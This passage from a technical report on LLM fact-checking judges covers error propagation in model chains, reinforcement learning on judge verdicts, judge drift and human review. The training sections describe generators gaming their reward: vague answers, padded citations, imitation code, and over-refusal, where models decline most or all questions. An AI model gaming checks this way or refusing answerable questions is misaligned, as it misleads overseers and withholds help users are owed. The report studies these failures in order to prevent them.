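| Reviewer's final text | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors missed 82 errors (23.7%) in the final text. Detection fell most between the researcher and the analyst, by 11.6 points for GPT-4o and 18.8 for the program. It fell again when the writer turned the calculations into prose, but stayed about the same after that because the reviewer made few changes to the content.

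In an example from the paper, the researcher's notes give Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the $63.1 billion in the filing. Anyone with the filing can find this mistake by comparing the two numbers. The analyst then reports that costs rose by 8.3%. That figure appears in no filing, so a checker has to work out which numbers produced it and repeat the calculation. The writer then attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, which gives the false figure a plausible explanation. The reviewer, who can only check the report for internal consistency, approves it.

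Some of the 82 errors may have dropped out of the text rather than gone undetected, because the table counts all 346 errors at every stage even though later models can leave a figure out. In a second experiment by Singh and Pawar, with a similar chain and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still identifiable in the final report. The paper also states that every error was detectable at the first stage, although by its own figures both detectors missed 2.3% of them there.

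The GPT-4o judge's accuracy is also hard to assess because the paper gives no false-alarm rate. A judge that flagged every number would have caught all 346 errors. The planted errors were large and purely numerical, while a real mistake might be a 2% slip or a misread sentence. The paper has no results for changes below 5%.

Singh and Pawar also tested some judges newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but only on the researcher's figures, where errors are easiest to find. Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0% of the errors, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%. All of these judges missed wrong dollar amounts more often than wrong percentages, since a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher. Singh and Pawar estimate that Qwen3.5 would catch 60% to 65% of the errors in the final text, but this assumes that its detection rate would fall as GPT-4o's did. A stronger model might be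 better at working backwards from a calculation, but it would still have no source to check a plausible figure against.

### Checking early in the chain

The second experiment compared checks at different points in a chain of Gemini 2.5 Flash models. Each check was a program that matched numbers against the true figures. One version ran the program once, on the final report. The other ran it after each of the first three stages and passed corrections to the next model.

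| | No check | Check at the end | Check after each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison exaggerates the importance of timing, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced the number left in the report. A final check that blocked bad reports or sent them back would have done better.

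What each check caught is stronger evidence for checking early. The check on the researcher's figures found 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three checks together found 76.9%, so the later two added almost nothing. Corrections had left only 24.6% of the planted errors in the writer's text by the third check, which found 10.7%, or roughly two-fifths of what was left. The paper interprets the 10.7% as a sign that errors in prose are nearly impossible to recover, but that percentage is based on all the planted errors, including those already corrected.

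An early check by a language model would be less reliable than one by a program that has the correct answers. The program changed a correct figure in only one of its 266 interventions. If the example judge checked each claim at three stages and made independent errors, it would reject 14% of true claims at least once. If a developer can run only one check, the best place for it is usually just before the models start to calculate, summarise or combine.

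### When an accepted claim becomes evidence

A false claim can do more damage once a system stores it. Suppose a support agent concludes that a shop allows returns for 60 days, when the real limit is 30, and the judge accepts the claim. The agent then saves the claim in its memory or adds it to the documents that the chatbot searches. The next time a reply mentions 60 days, the search may return the stored note as evidence, and a groundedness judge should then accept the claim, as with Thomas Germain's invented hot dog championship. The example judge accepts 20% of unsupported claims and 95% of supported ones, so storing the false claim after the first mistake raises its chance of passing from 20% to 95%.

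Singh and Pawar recommend checking every claim before an agent writes it to memory, because each later agent that reads the memory will inherit any errors in it. The recommendation is a reasonable inference from their results, but their experiments did not include a memory.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the errors that a filter had accepted into a dataset. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the known one. Three people with mathematics PhDs then re-marked 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models marked larger samples.

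| Attempts before the program accepted a solution | Faulty according to the mathematicians | Faulty according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Faulty according to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The program only compared final answers, so it also accepted lucky guesses and solutions with faulty reasoning. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large for that. It matches the retry arithmetic, where late acceptances are the least trustworthy. Allowing more attempts also adds these doubtful solutions to the dataset. In a related experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, going from 2 attempts to 16 increased the number of training examples from 5,246 to 16,241.

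Rechecking the stored data with a language model may not solve the problem. In the last group, the two models flagged 24.4% and 12.6% of solutions, while the mathematicians found fault with 49%. Even if every flag was right, removing the flagged solutions would leave at least half of the faulty ones in the dataset. Later users would also see that the dataset had passed two checks.

### Sources, doubts and corrections

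An early check reduces the errors that enter a chain or a store, and keeping the source with each claim gives later judges a chance to find those it misses. If the Boeing report linked its 8.3% to the two cost figures and each figure to a page of the filing, the reviewer could repeat the calculation instead of only checking the report for consistency. Singh and Pawar suggest passing structured data or citations between models for this reason, but they did not test the idea. A stored claim has to link to the original document, because a link to another of the agent's notes hides where the claim came from.

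Keeping a claim's source does not help if the source is wrong, and some claims have no source. A system can still show that such a claim is uncertain by recording that it is a model's conclusion, which judge accepted it, when, and on which attempt. In the worked example with 1,000 questions, the attempt number alone separates a group of accepted answers of which 2.3% are false from a group of which 86% are false. *GSAR* (2026), a design for checking reports by teams of AI agents, limits how many times the system can start again. If the evidence still does not support the report at that limit, the system returns the report flagged as degraded.

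A flag or correction works only if the next model acts on it, and Singh and Pawar's results suggest that models often don't. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught a wrong figure and passed on the right one, the next model dropped the wrong figure but did not use the correction, leaving a gap in the report. This contributed to the lower quality scores for the chain with three checks. It is safer to have code act on flags and corrections, for example by inserting the correct figure or by keeping unconfirmed notes out of the documents that a judge can use as evidence.

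## Training a model on the judge's verdicts

Training on the judge's verdicts changes the generator itself, unlike retrying or storing answers. It can make the generator more truthful or teach it to repeat the judge's mistakes.

### From a verdict to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs with a number, the reward, and adjusts the model to earn more of it. A common method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

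1. The generator writes several different answers to the same question.
2. The judge marks each answer, and code turns a yes into a reward of 1 and a no into 0.
3. The code subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The code adjusts the generator to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A penalty usually keeps the generator close to the original model.

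Suppose the generator writes one true answer and three false ones, and the judge accepts the true answer and one of the false ones. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the two accepted answers each have an advantage of +1 and the two rejected answers each have −1. Training then reinforces the accepted false answer as much as the true one. If the judge gives all four answers the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that question.

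A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers that the developer collects in advance. It trains the generator to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

### Why false acceptances do more damage in training

The false answers in an offline test are fixed, but in training the generator can learn to write more of the kind the judge accepts. Suppose the example judge accepts every vague false answer and rejects every specific one, and a fifth of the generator's false answers are vague. The judge then rejects 80% of false answers, a specificity of 0.80. If the generator learns to give vague answers to questions it would otherwise get wrong, the judge will accept nearly all its false answers, and specificity will fall towards 0 even though the judge hasn't changed. A consistent false rejection usually does less harm, because the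 generator can still earn the reward by rewording the true answer.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compares real training with an idealised case in which training acts as a filter. It moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones without changing the odds among the accepted answers. For a question that the generator gets right half the time, the example judge at first accepts 57.5% of answers. If the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict, training raises the accepted share towards 100% and true accuracy from 50% to 82.6%, the same ceiling as for unlimited retries. A developer who saw only the verdicts would therefore think the generator was almost perfect.

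Actual training can do worse than the filter. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accuracy falls while the reward rises. For a judge that never rejects a true answer,

accuracy = accepted share × (1 − share of accepted answers that are false)

If the share of answers the judge accepts rises from 60% to 90%, while the share of accepted answers that are false rises from 10% to 45%, accuracy falls from 54% to 49.5%.

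### What training for factuality has achieved

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues used yes/no verdicts to repair DPO data in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026). People and models had already chosen the better answer in each pair, but they sometimes preferred a fluent false answer to a true one. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as factual or hallucinated, and code swapped the chosen and rejected answers when only the rejected one was factual. The training also put extra weight on pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer.

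The method lowered the hallucination rate of six of the seven models tested. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, but Gemma 2 2B's rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. Ordinary DPO, without the factuality labels, raised the rate for five of the seven. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of the gain could come from models learning to give answers that it wrongly scores as factual. Two checks make it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, and Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, which can be scored without a judge.

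In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. The judge, Qwen3-32B, checked each reply against retrieved web pages, and a single contradiction reduced the reward to 0. The share of unsupported claims in the trained model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, as measured by different judges from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The training judge looked only for contradictions, so it could accept an invented detail that the pages never mentioned. The evaluation required support for each claim, so replacing contradicted claims with unmentioned ones would not have lowered the share.

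The generator improved mainly by leaving out claims it was likely to get wrong. Its biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The generator answered "I don't know" to 55.2% of the questions, and correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. But when the penalty for diverging from the original model was too weak, the generator earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative replies.

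Rewarding the share of supported claims creates a different problem, because a model can score well by giving correct facts that don't answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta saw this in an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The team therefore tried combining three rewards: one for the share of claims that were supported, one for the number of supported claims, and one for replies that a judge preferred to the original model's. The table gives averages over six benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B.

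| What the reward counted | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per reply | Replies preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The training with the best factuality scores produced the least helpful replies. Adding the preference reward prevented this but lowered factuality scores by a few points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models as judges for training and evaluation, but both checked claims with the same method, VeriScore. The team did not have people check the results because it considered that too expensive.

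Independent tests have so far been discouraging. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods, including Meta's, and none reproduced in full. They also trained the same Llama model with each method. Only two results were significantly better than those of the model before this training. One came from a method that had shortened the model's biographies to about a sentence, and the other was a gain of 1.7 points for Meta's method on a combined measure of accuracy and detail. The researchers ran each method only once and with less training than the original studies used, only a tenth as much for Meta's method. Their results do not refute the published gains, which still lack independent confirmation.

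Amatya and colleagues also had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, so accepting false claims was not its main weakness. It also accepted true claims that had nothing to do with the question, and the reward in Meta's method rose with the number of such claims. A judge that checks only whether claims are true can therefore reward a poor reply even when all its verdicts are correct.

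Other studies report the same tendency to say less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that avoid hallucinations by putting less information in their replies. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) tries to prevent this by also rewarding replies for covering a list of points that a good answer should include. Developers can also reward the reasoning that comes before an answer. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a judge checks whether evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning. *Enhancing Reliability* found that rewarding the reasoning brought little benefit relative to the large amount of computation it required.

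### The case for tolerating random errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and code. Some conclude that training tolerates many errors, while others conclude that a few errors can ruin it. The review attributes most of this disagreement to the type of error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is true. The chance of a systematic error depends on some other feature of the answer, such as its format, so a generator can learn to trigger or avoid the error.

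If the example judge's errors are random, a true answer receives an average reward of 0.95 and a false one 0.20. The difference, 0.75, is the judge's J. Random errors therefore multiply the training signal by J, which weakens it without changing its direction. Theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is 0, and collapse when it is negative.

Several experiments support this. In one, researchers flipped the verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions, which reduced J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4. The kind of error also mattered. On coding tasks, a model scored 20.8 with correct verdicts. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when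 most were false acceptances.

Faulty rewards can also look harmless when a model is tested on questions it has already seen. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with completely random rewards raised its score on the same mathematics test by 21.4 points, close to the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the questions. Most of these gains disappeared on a newer test.

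A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct the training signal for random errors. One method estimates the false rejection rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second model. This method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 in an experiment where false rejections depended on the answer's format. The correction failed when the answer key contained the generator's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. This limitation is serious for factuality because judges and generators often make the same factual errors.

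### Errors that a generator can learn to repeat

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always check the answer, and built systematic errors into the program that gave the rewards. In one version, the program accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When that word was a polite opening, which did not interfere with the arithmetic, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under correct verdicts. When the word was one the generator associated with writing code, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the generator included the word by writing imitation code followed by an arbitrary number.

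The initial error rate did not predict the result. In another version, the program accepted answers close to the correct one. Allowing errors only above the correct answer or only below it halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but training ended worse, possibly because the generator learned to aim too high or too low. False rejections were much less harmful. When the program rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to reply in Chinese and then learned to do the sums.

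Li and colleagues kept the false acceptance rate fixed and changed how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Their generator was a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. When the judge accepted a wrong answer on only one question, that answer became rarer, because the other 63 questions trained the model not to give it. When the judge accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 questions, none of them trained the model against it. Wrong answers' share of the probability the model gave to accepted answers fell from 12.8% to 2.5% in the first case and rose to 16.0% in the second. True accuracy ended at 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

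Results in the second case varied widely between runs, and with some training settings even the rare wrong answers spread. But more widely shared wrong answers consistently did more harm than less widely shared ones. In a later test, two repairs to the judge that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart. This suggests fixing a factuality judge's general habits, such as accepting vague answers on every subject, before isolated errors, such as a wrong date for one person.

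Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task closer to explanation. Their model had to identify which facts had led a set of access rules to allow or block a request, and a program could compute the correct reasons exactly. One faulty check tested only whether the facts the model cited were enough to determine the decision. Trained on this check, the model learned to cite about eight facts when three were enough. Its score on the check reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

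Before training, the researchers measured how often each check preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high. These measurements, with a short trial run, predicted what kind of failure would follow but did not reliably predict how much damage it would do. An LLM judge that read the explanations was imperfect but did about as well as the exact program, presumably because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

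None of these three experiments used a factuality judge on ordinary text, but such a judge's errors are more like the systematic ones because it tends to repeat the same verdict and miss the same kinds of claim. The extra citations also resemble the irrelevant facts about immigration law. The nearest evidence in Gupta and Joshi's review comes from medicine, where a judge marked answers against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Better judges help, but nobody has measured how accurate a factuality judge must be for training to be safe. Almost all the training studies in the review (44 of 46) used a Qwen model, so the results may not hold for other model families.

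### A separate judge and human labels

A developer should evaluate the trained generator with a judge that was not used in training. This can expose answers that score well only with the judge used in training, but not errors that both judges make. Two judges with the same instructions will miss the same problem, as both versions of VeriScore did with relevance. The developer should therefore also track the length of replies, the number of claims, their relevance and how often the generator declines to answer. If the judge's score rises while replies become shorter or less relevant, more training on the same reward will probably make them worse.

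Some errors will show up only in human labels. Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record which accepted answers are false, even if the record includes every question, answer, verdict and setting. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts, so a run in which all accepted answers are true can leave the same record as one in which some are false. Any alarm based on the record would go off equally often in both. Moya and colleagues also describe a way to use correctness labels on some of the accepted answers to steer training away from the errors. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy.

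People should periodically label the generator's current answers, because labels from before training describe a different mix of errors. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which trained models to recall facts, compared its Qwen judge's verdicts with people's on 200 answers from before and after training. Agreement rose from 89% to 95%, and the judge accepted no answer that people rejected. This is good evidence against large-scale exploitation of the judge. But even if all 200 answers had been wrong, the judge's true false-acceptance rate could still have been 1.5%.

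Labelling 100 accepted answers at the start of training and another 100 later is enough to detect a large rise in the share that are false, such as from 5% to 20%, but a rise from 5% to 8% could easily be chance.

Labels can also supply some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty program with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact program in one step out of ten largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, but they had to use it in every second step to prevent the collapse. Each run had 500 steps of 256 answers, so without an exact program, people would have to label 12,800 answers to cover one step in ten. At the four minutes per example that Seo and colleagues needed for disputed claims, that would take over 850 hours. For most developers, human labels will be more practical for monitoring than for rewards.

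### Credit for "I don't know"

If only correct answers earn a reward, a generator gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. A reward for admitting uncertainty changes this. The generator then does better to answer only if its probability of being right is above

(reward for "I don't know" − reward for a false answer) / (reward for a true answer − reward for a false answer)

The table compares four schemes. *TruthRL* (2025) scores "I don't know" halfway between a true answer and a false one. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues re-tested, scores it higher, and the table includes only the correctness part of KnowRL's reward. The last column assumes that the judge always recognises an "I don't know".

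| Scheme | True answer | "I don't know" | False answer | Answering pays above, perfect judge | Answering pays above, example judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Always pays |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | 40% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% | 62% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never pays | Never pays |

The example judge's false acceptances make guessing more attractive, so the developer has to give more credit for "I don't know" to get the same caution as with a perfect judge. In the last scheme, the reward alone never favours answering, since "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer and carries no risk. The generator kept answering questions it knew because the penalty held it close to the original model, so the strength of that penalty matters a lot.

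Training can make a model too cautious. When Amatya and colleagues trained with KnowRL's published learning rate, or left out its preparatory stage, every run ended with the model refusing to answer. Teaching a model to decline only questions that have no answer seems safer, and *Enhancing Reliability* found that this did not hurt performance on other tasks.

Refusals can also make a score misleading. When Amatya and colleagues tested another method, FLAME, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but only because it declined more often. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. A developer should therefore report both figures and the share of questions the model declined.

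## Checking the judge after release and referring cases to people

An offline test of the judge can go out of date for several reasons, one of which is that training changes the generator.

### What makes a test lapse

| Change | Base rate | Sensitivity and specificity | How it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the judge, or a new prompt | Stays the same | Either or both can move | Verdicts change on a fixed set of claims |
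| New generator | Usually moves | Can move if its style or its mistakes differ | New labels on its answers; the fixed set shows nothing |
| New topics | Often moves | Can move if the judge knows less or the evidence is worse | New labels, broken down by topic |
| Facts change after the judge's training | Rises if the generator is out of date too | Both can fall if the judge works from memory | Labels based on current sources; old labels hide it |
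| Users or authors adapt to the judge | Can rise | Specificity falls | Similar false claims keep appearing among accepted answers |

Sometimes only the base rate changes, for example when a new generator makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds. The developer then has to recalculate how likely a verdict is to be right, but can keep using the judge's tested error rates.

Many developers watch the share of answers the judge accepts because this needs no labels, but that share is a poor guide to what has changed. The next table starts with the example judge at a base rate of 5% and changes one quantity at a time.

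| Change | Accepted share | Share of released answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 1.1% |
| Sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| Specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 | 92.3% | 2.2% |
| Base rate doubles to 10% | 87.5% | 2.3% |

The fall in specificity doubles the number of false answers that users see, yet the accepted share rises by a percentage point, as if the generator had improved slightly. The fall in sensitivity and the worse generator produce almost the same accepted share, but only the worse generator makes the released answers much less reliable.

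### Judges that changed between versions

The largest measured change comes from peer review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. On one sample, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the papers good enough to accept. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released seven months later, rated 12% good enough, and human reviewers rated 31% good enough. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated good enough was 52 points lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, and no paper moved from reject to accept. When Guo told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, the gap on the first sample was still 79 points.

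The two versions ranked papers fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.73), so much of the change was in where they set the threshold. Closer reading may also explain some of it. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12, and another model found that the papers' text supported a similar share of the weaknesses from each version (83% for Opus 5.5 and 87% for Opus 4.6).

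A newer judge is not always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of open models as judges of research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and the direction of the change for Gemma was uncertain. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though its written comments described each proposal's specific faults. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that one update to Claude Sonnet moved scores by 45 points and the next moved them 133 points in the opposite direction.

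Individual verdicts can change even when the average score stays stable. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge of about 1,500 chatbot answers. The average correctness score changed by just −0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models gave the same score to only 70% of the answers.

None of these studies measured yes/no verdicts on factual claims. Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on PARCEL's legal claims, but even an improvement makes the old error rates wrong, along with any threshold or corrected score that depends on them.

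### New generators, changed facts and people who adapt

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) used the same judges on answers from two generators. With web evidence, Qwen3-14B gave correct verdicts on 88% of Qwen3-8B's answers to PopQA questions but only 77% of Llama 3.1 70B's. These are overall accuracies, so they do not show which kind of error became more common. In Fiedler's biology test, the difference was mainly in false rejections.

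Changed facts are hard to detect by repeating an old test. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (2026), Brian Earp describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 in January 2026 why María Corina Machado had received the prize. It insisted on a false claim about recent history. A judge missing the same information would reject true claims about the event and accept outdated ones. If the test labels predate the event, they will match the judge's outdated verdicts.

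Web evidence can help, but search results change too. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months. The overlap between the old and new pages was 0.47 on one question set and 0.40 on another, where 1 means identical, but the judge's error rate changed by only about a point. Both sets contain mostly questions with settled answers, so the result may not apply to claims about prices, laws or office-holders.

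People can also learn what a judge accepts. A company that knows a chatbot checks replies against web pages can publish a page making the claim it wants repeated, as Germain did with the hot dog championship. The evidence on how quickly such adaptation happens is mixed. Zhang and Yang looked over six rounds for gains specific to one judge and found no moderate or large ones, but they did not test a system that remembers earlier rounds. The generators in the last section had far more practice and learned to exploit their judges.

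### Re-scoring a fixed set of claims

A developer can detect changes in a judge by rerunning it on the same set of human-labeled claims. Because the claims and labels stay the same, any change in the results beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the judge.

Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new version of a judge with about 200 calls before switching to it. The developer first checks whether nearly all scores have collapsed onto one value, and if so, rejects the new judge. The next check is whether the items have changed order, which would mean re-scoring old items. Finally, if only the average has moved, the developer adjusts the scale. For a yes/no judge, the developer would compare the two versions' sensitivity and specificity and count the verdicts that flipped. The claims should come from real use, because Gemma's new version looked clearly stricter on a partly artificial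 set, but the difference was about a third as large on ordinary proposals and could have been due to chance.

A provider may also change a model without notice, so Li's method re-scores labelled items continuously. Running an ordinary statistical test after every new result causes many false alarms, because each test is another chance to be wrong. In Li's simulations, this raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

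Li instead uses a betting rule. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has moved from its original average. After each re-scored item, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (original average gap − new gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier results only. A second bet with the sign reversed looks for movement in the other direction. If the judge has not changed, the money does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A developer who accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm can therefore check a single bet after every item and raise the alarm when one unit has become ten. Li ran ten bets at once, for five scores in two directions, and raised the threshold to 100.

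With 200 labelled items and one re-scoring for every five live answers, this method detected the switch between Gemini models in all 60 simulated runs, typically about 500 answers after the switch. With 50 items and one re-scoring for every 20 answers, it detected the switch in only four. The method also helps to show whether a falling score is due to the chatbot or the judge. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the chatbot appeared to get worse although it hadn't, and re-scoring the labelled items correctly showed that the judge was the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

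### Auditing live verdicts

A fixed set cannot reveal changes in the generator, the topics or the world, so the developer also needs labels on current answers. Complaints are no substitute. People who complain about a blocked answer can only point to false rejections, and people who receive a false answer may never notice. A monthly audit could work like this:

1. The system records every answer with its verdict, topic, evidence, and the versions of the judge and generator.
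2. The developer draws one random sample of accepted answers and another of rejected ones.
3. People label both samples against current sources, without seeing the verdicts.
4. The developer multiplies the share of false answers in each sample by the size of the group it came from.
5. The developer compares the resulting base rate, sensitivity and specificity with the offline test.

Suppose the example judge checks 10,000 answers, accepts 9,125 and rejects 875. If we estimate from the labels that 1.1% of the accepted answers and 46% of the rejected ones are false, that makes about 100 and 400 false answers, respectively. The base rate of false answers is then 500/10,000 = 5%, and specificity is 400/500 = 0.80.

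The sample of accepted answers needs to be large. If 1.1% of released answers are false, a monthly sample of 300 contains about three false ones on average. An alarm set at seven false answers would go off by chance in about 5% of months, but would go off only about half the time if the true rate doubled to 2.2%. With 1,200 labeled answers and an alarm set at 20, the developer would catch a doubling about nine times in ten. Pooling four months of samples would provide that many, but a sudden change could then go unnoticed for months.

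Averages over all topics can also hide a problem. When Li made a chatbot slightly worse on one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics did not detect the drop at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately did. Tracking topics separately is difficult with small samples, since 300 labels spread over ten topics leave 30 for each.

### Sampling where judges disagree

A second judge can help the developer find false acceptances with fewer labels. Suppose a second judge checks 10,000 released answers, 110 of them false. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.25, as Gorbett and colleagues measured, the second judge rejects about 440 answers, including 66 of the false ones. It accepts the other 9,560, including 44 false ones. The developer can divide 300 labels between the rejected and accepted answers in different ways.

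| Labels on disputed answers | Labels on undisputed answers | False answers found on average | Approximate 95% margin for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (random sample) | 287 | 3 | ±1.2 points |
| 60 | 240 | 10 | ±0.9 points |
| 150 | 150 | 23 | ±1.1 points |
| 300 | 0 | 45 | No estimate |

The results have to be weighted by the size of each group. If people find 9 false answers among 60 disputed ones and 1 among 240 undisputed ones, the overall rate is

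0.044 × 9/60 + 0.956 × 1/240 = 1.1%

because 4.4% of the released answers are disputed. The unweighted share, 10 out of 300, would triple the apparent error rate.

Labelling mostly disputed answers is a good way to find mistakes to learn from, but it leaves too few labels for the errors that both judges miss, which are 40% of all errors here. Even the best split in the table improves precision only modestly, giving about the same precision as 500 random labels. Sampling by a model's uncertainty may not help. Li cites a proof that, for prediction-powered estimates of an average, it is no better than a fixed sampling rate when samples are large.

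### Setting a referral line with a guarantee

A system can let the judge decide the clear cases and refer the rest to people. The developer has to choose how confident the judge must be to decide alone. A good confidence score does not by itself limit the error rate (*SCOPE*, 2026), so newer methods use labelled data to set this threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for judges that choose the better of two answers. On a set where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the paper's method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases.

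Badshah and colleagues apply the idea to factual answers. Their judge first gives a verdict from memory. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it refers the answer to a person. They measure uncertainty from the probabilities p and 1 − p that the judge gives to "True" and "False":

uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The uncertainty score is 0 when the judge is certain and highest when p is one half. For each possible threshold, the method counts the judge's wrong verdicts on labelled answers with scores below it and calculates the 95% upper limit on the true error rate. It then chooses the threshold that lets the judge decide the most cases while keeping this upper limit within the developer's target. With a target of 5% and 300 decided answers, the judge could make at most 8 errors, or 2.7%, because the upper limit for 9 errors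 is slightly above 5%.

The table shows the share of answers that Qwen3-14B could decide without a person.

| Question set | 10% target, Qwen3-8B's answers | 10% target, Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 20% target, Qwen3-8B's answers | 20% target, Llama 3.1 70B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 5% | 81% | 51% |
| PopQA | 89% | 4% | 100% | 77% |
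| HotpotQA | 26% | 7% | 86% | 53% |

On average, the error rate stayed within the target for every judge, generator and question set. But the targets in the table are high, and at 5% the judge could decide 0% to 21% of Qwen3-8B's answers, leaving the rest to people. Even at a 10% target, reviewers would have to check 7,400 of every 10,000 HotpotQA answers from Qwen3-8B, which would take almost 500 hours at four minutes each. These judges are small, and a stronger one should be able to decide more.

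### What the guarantee assumes

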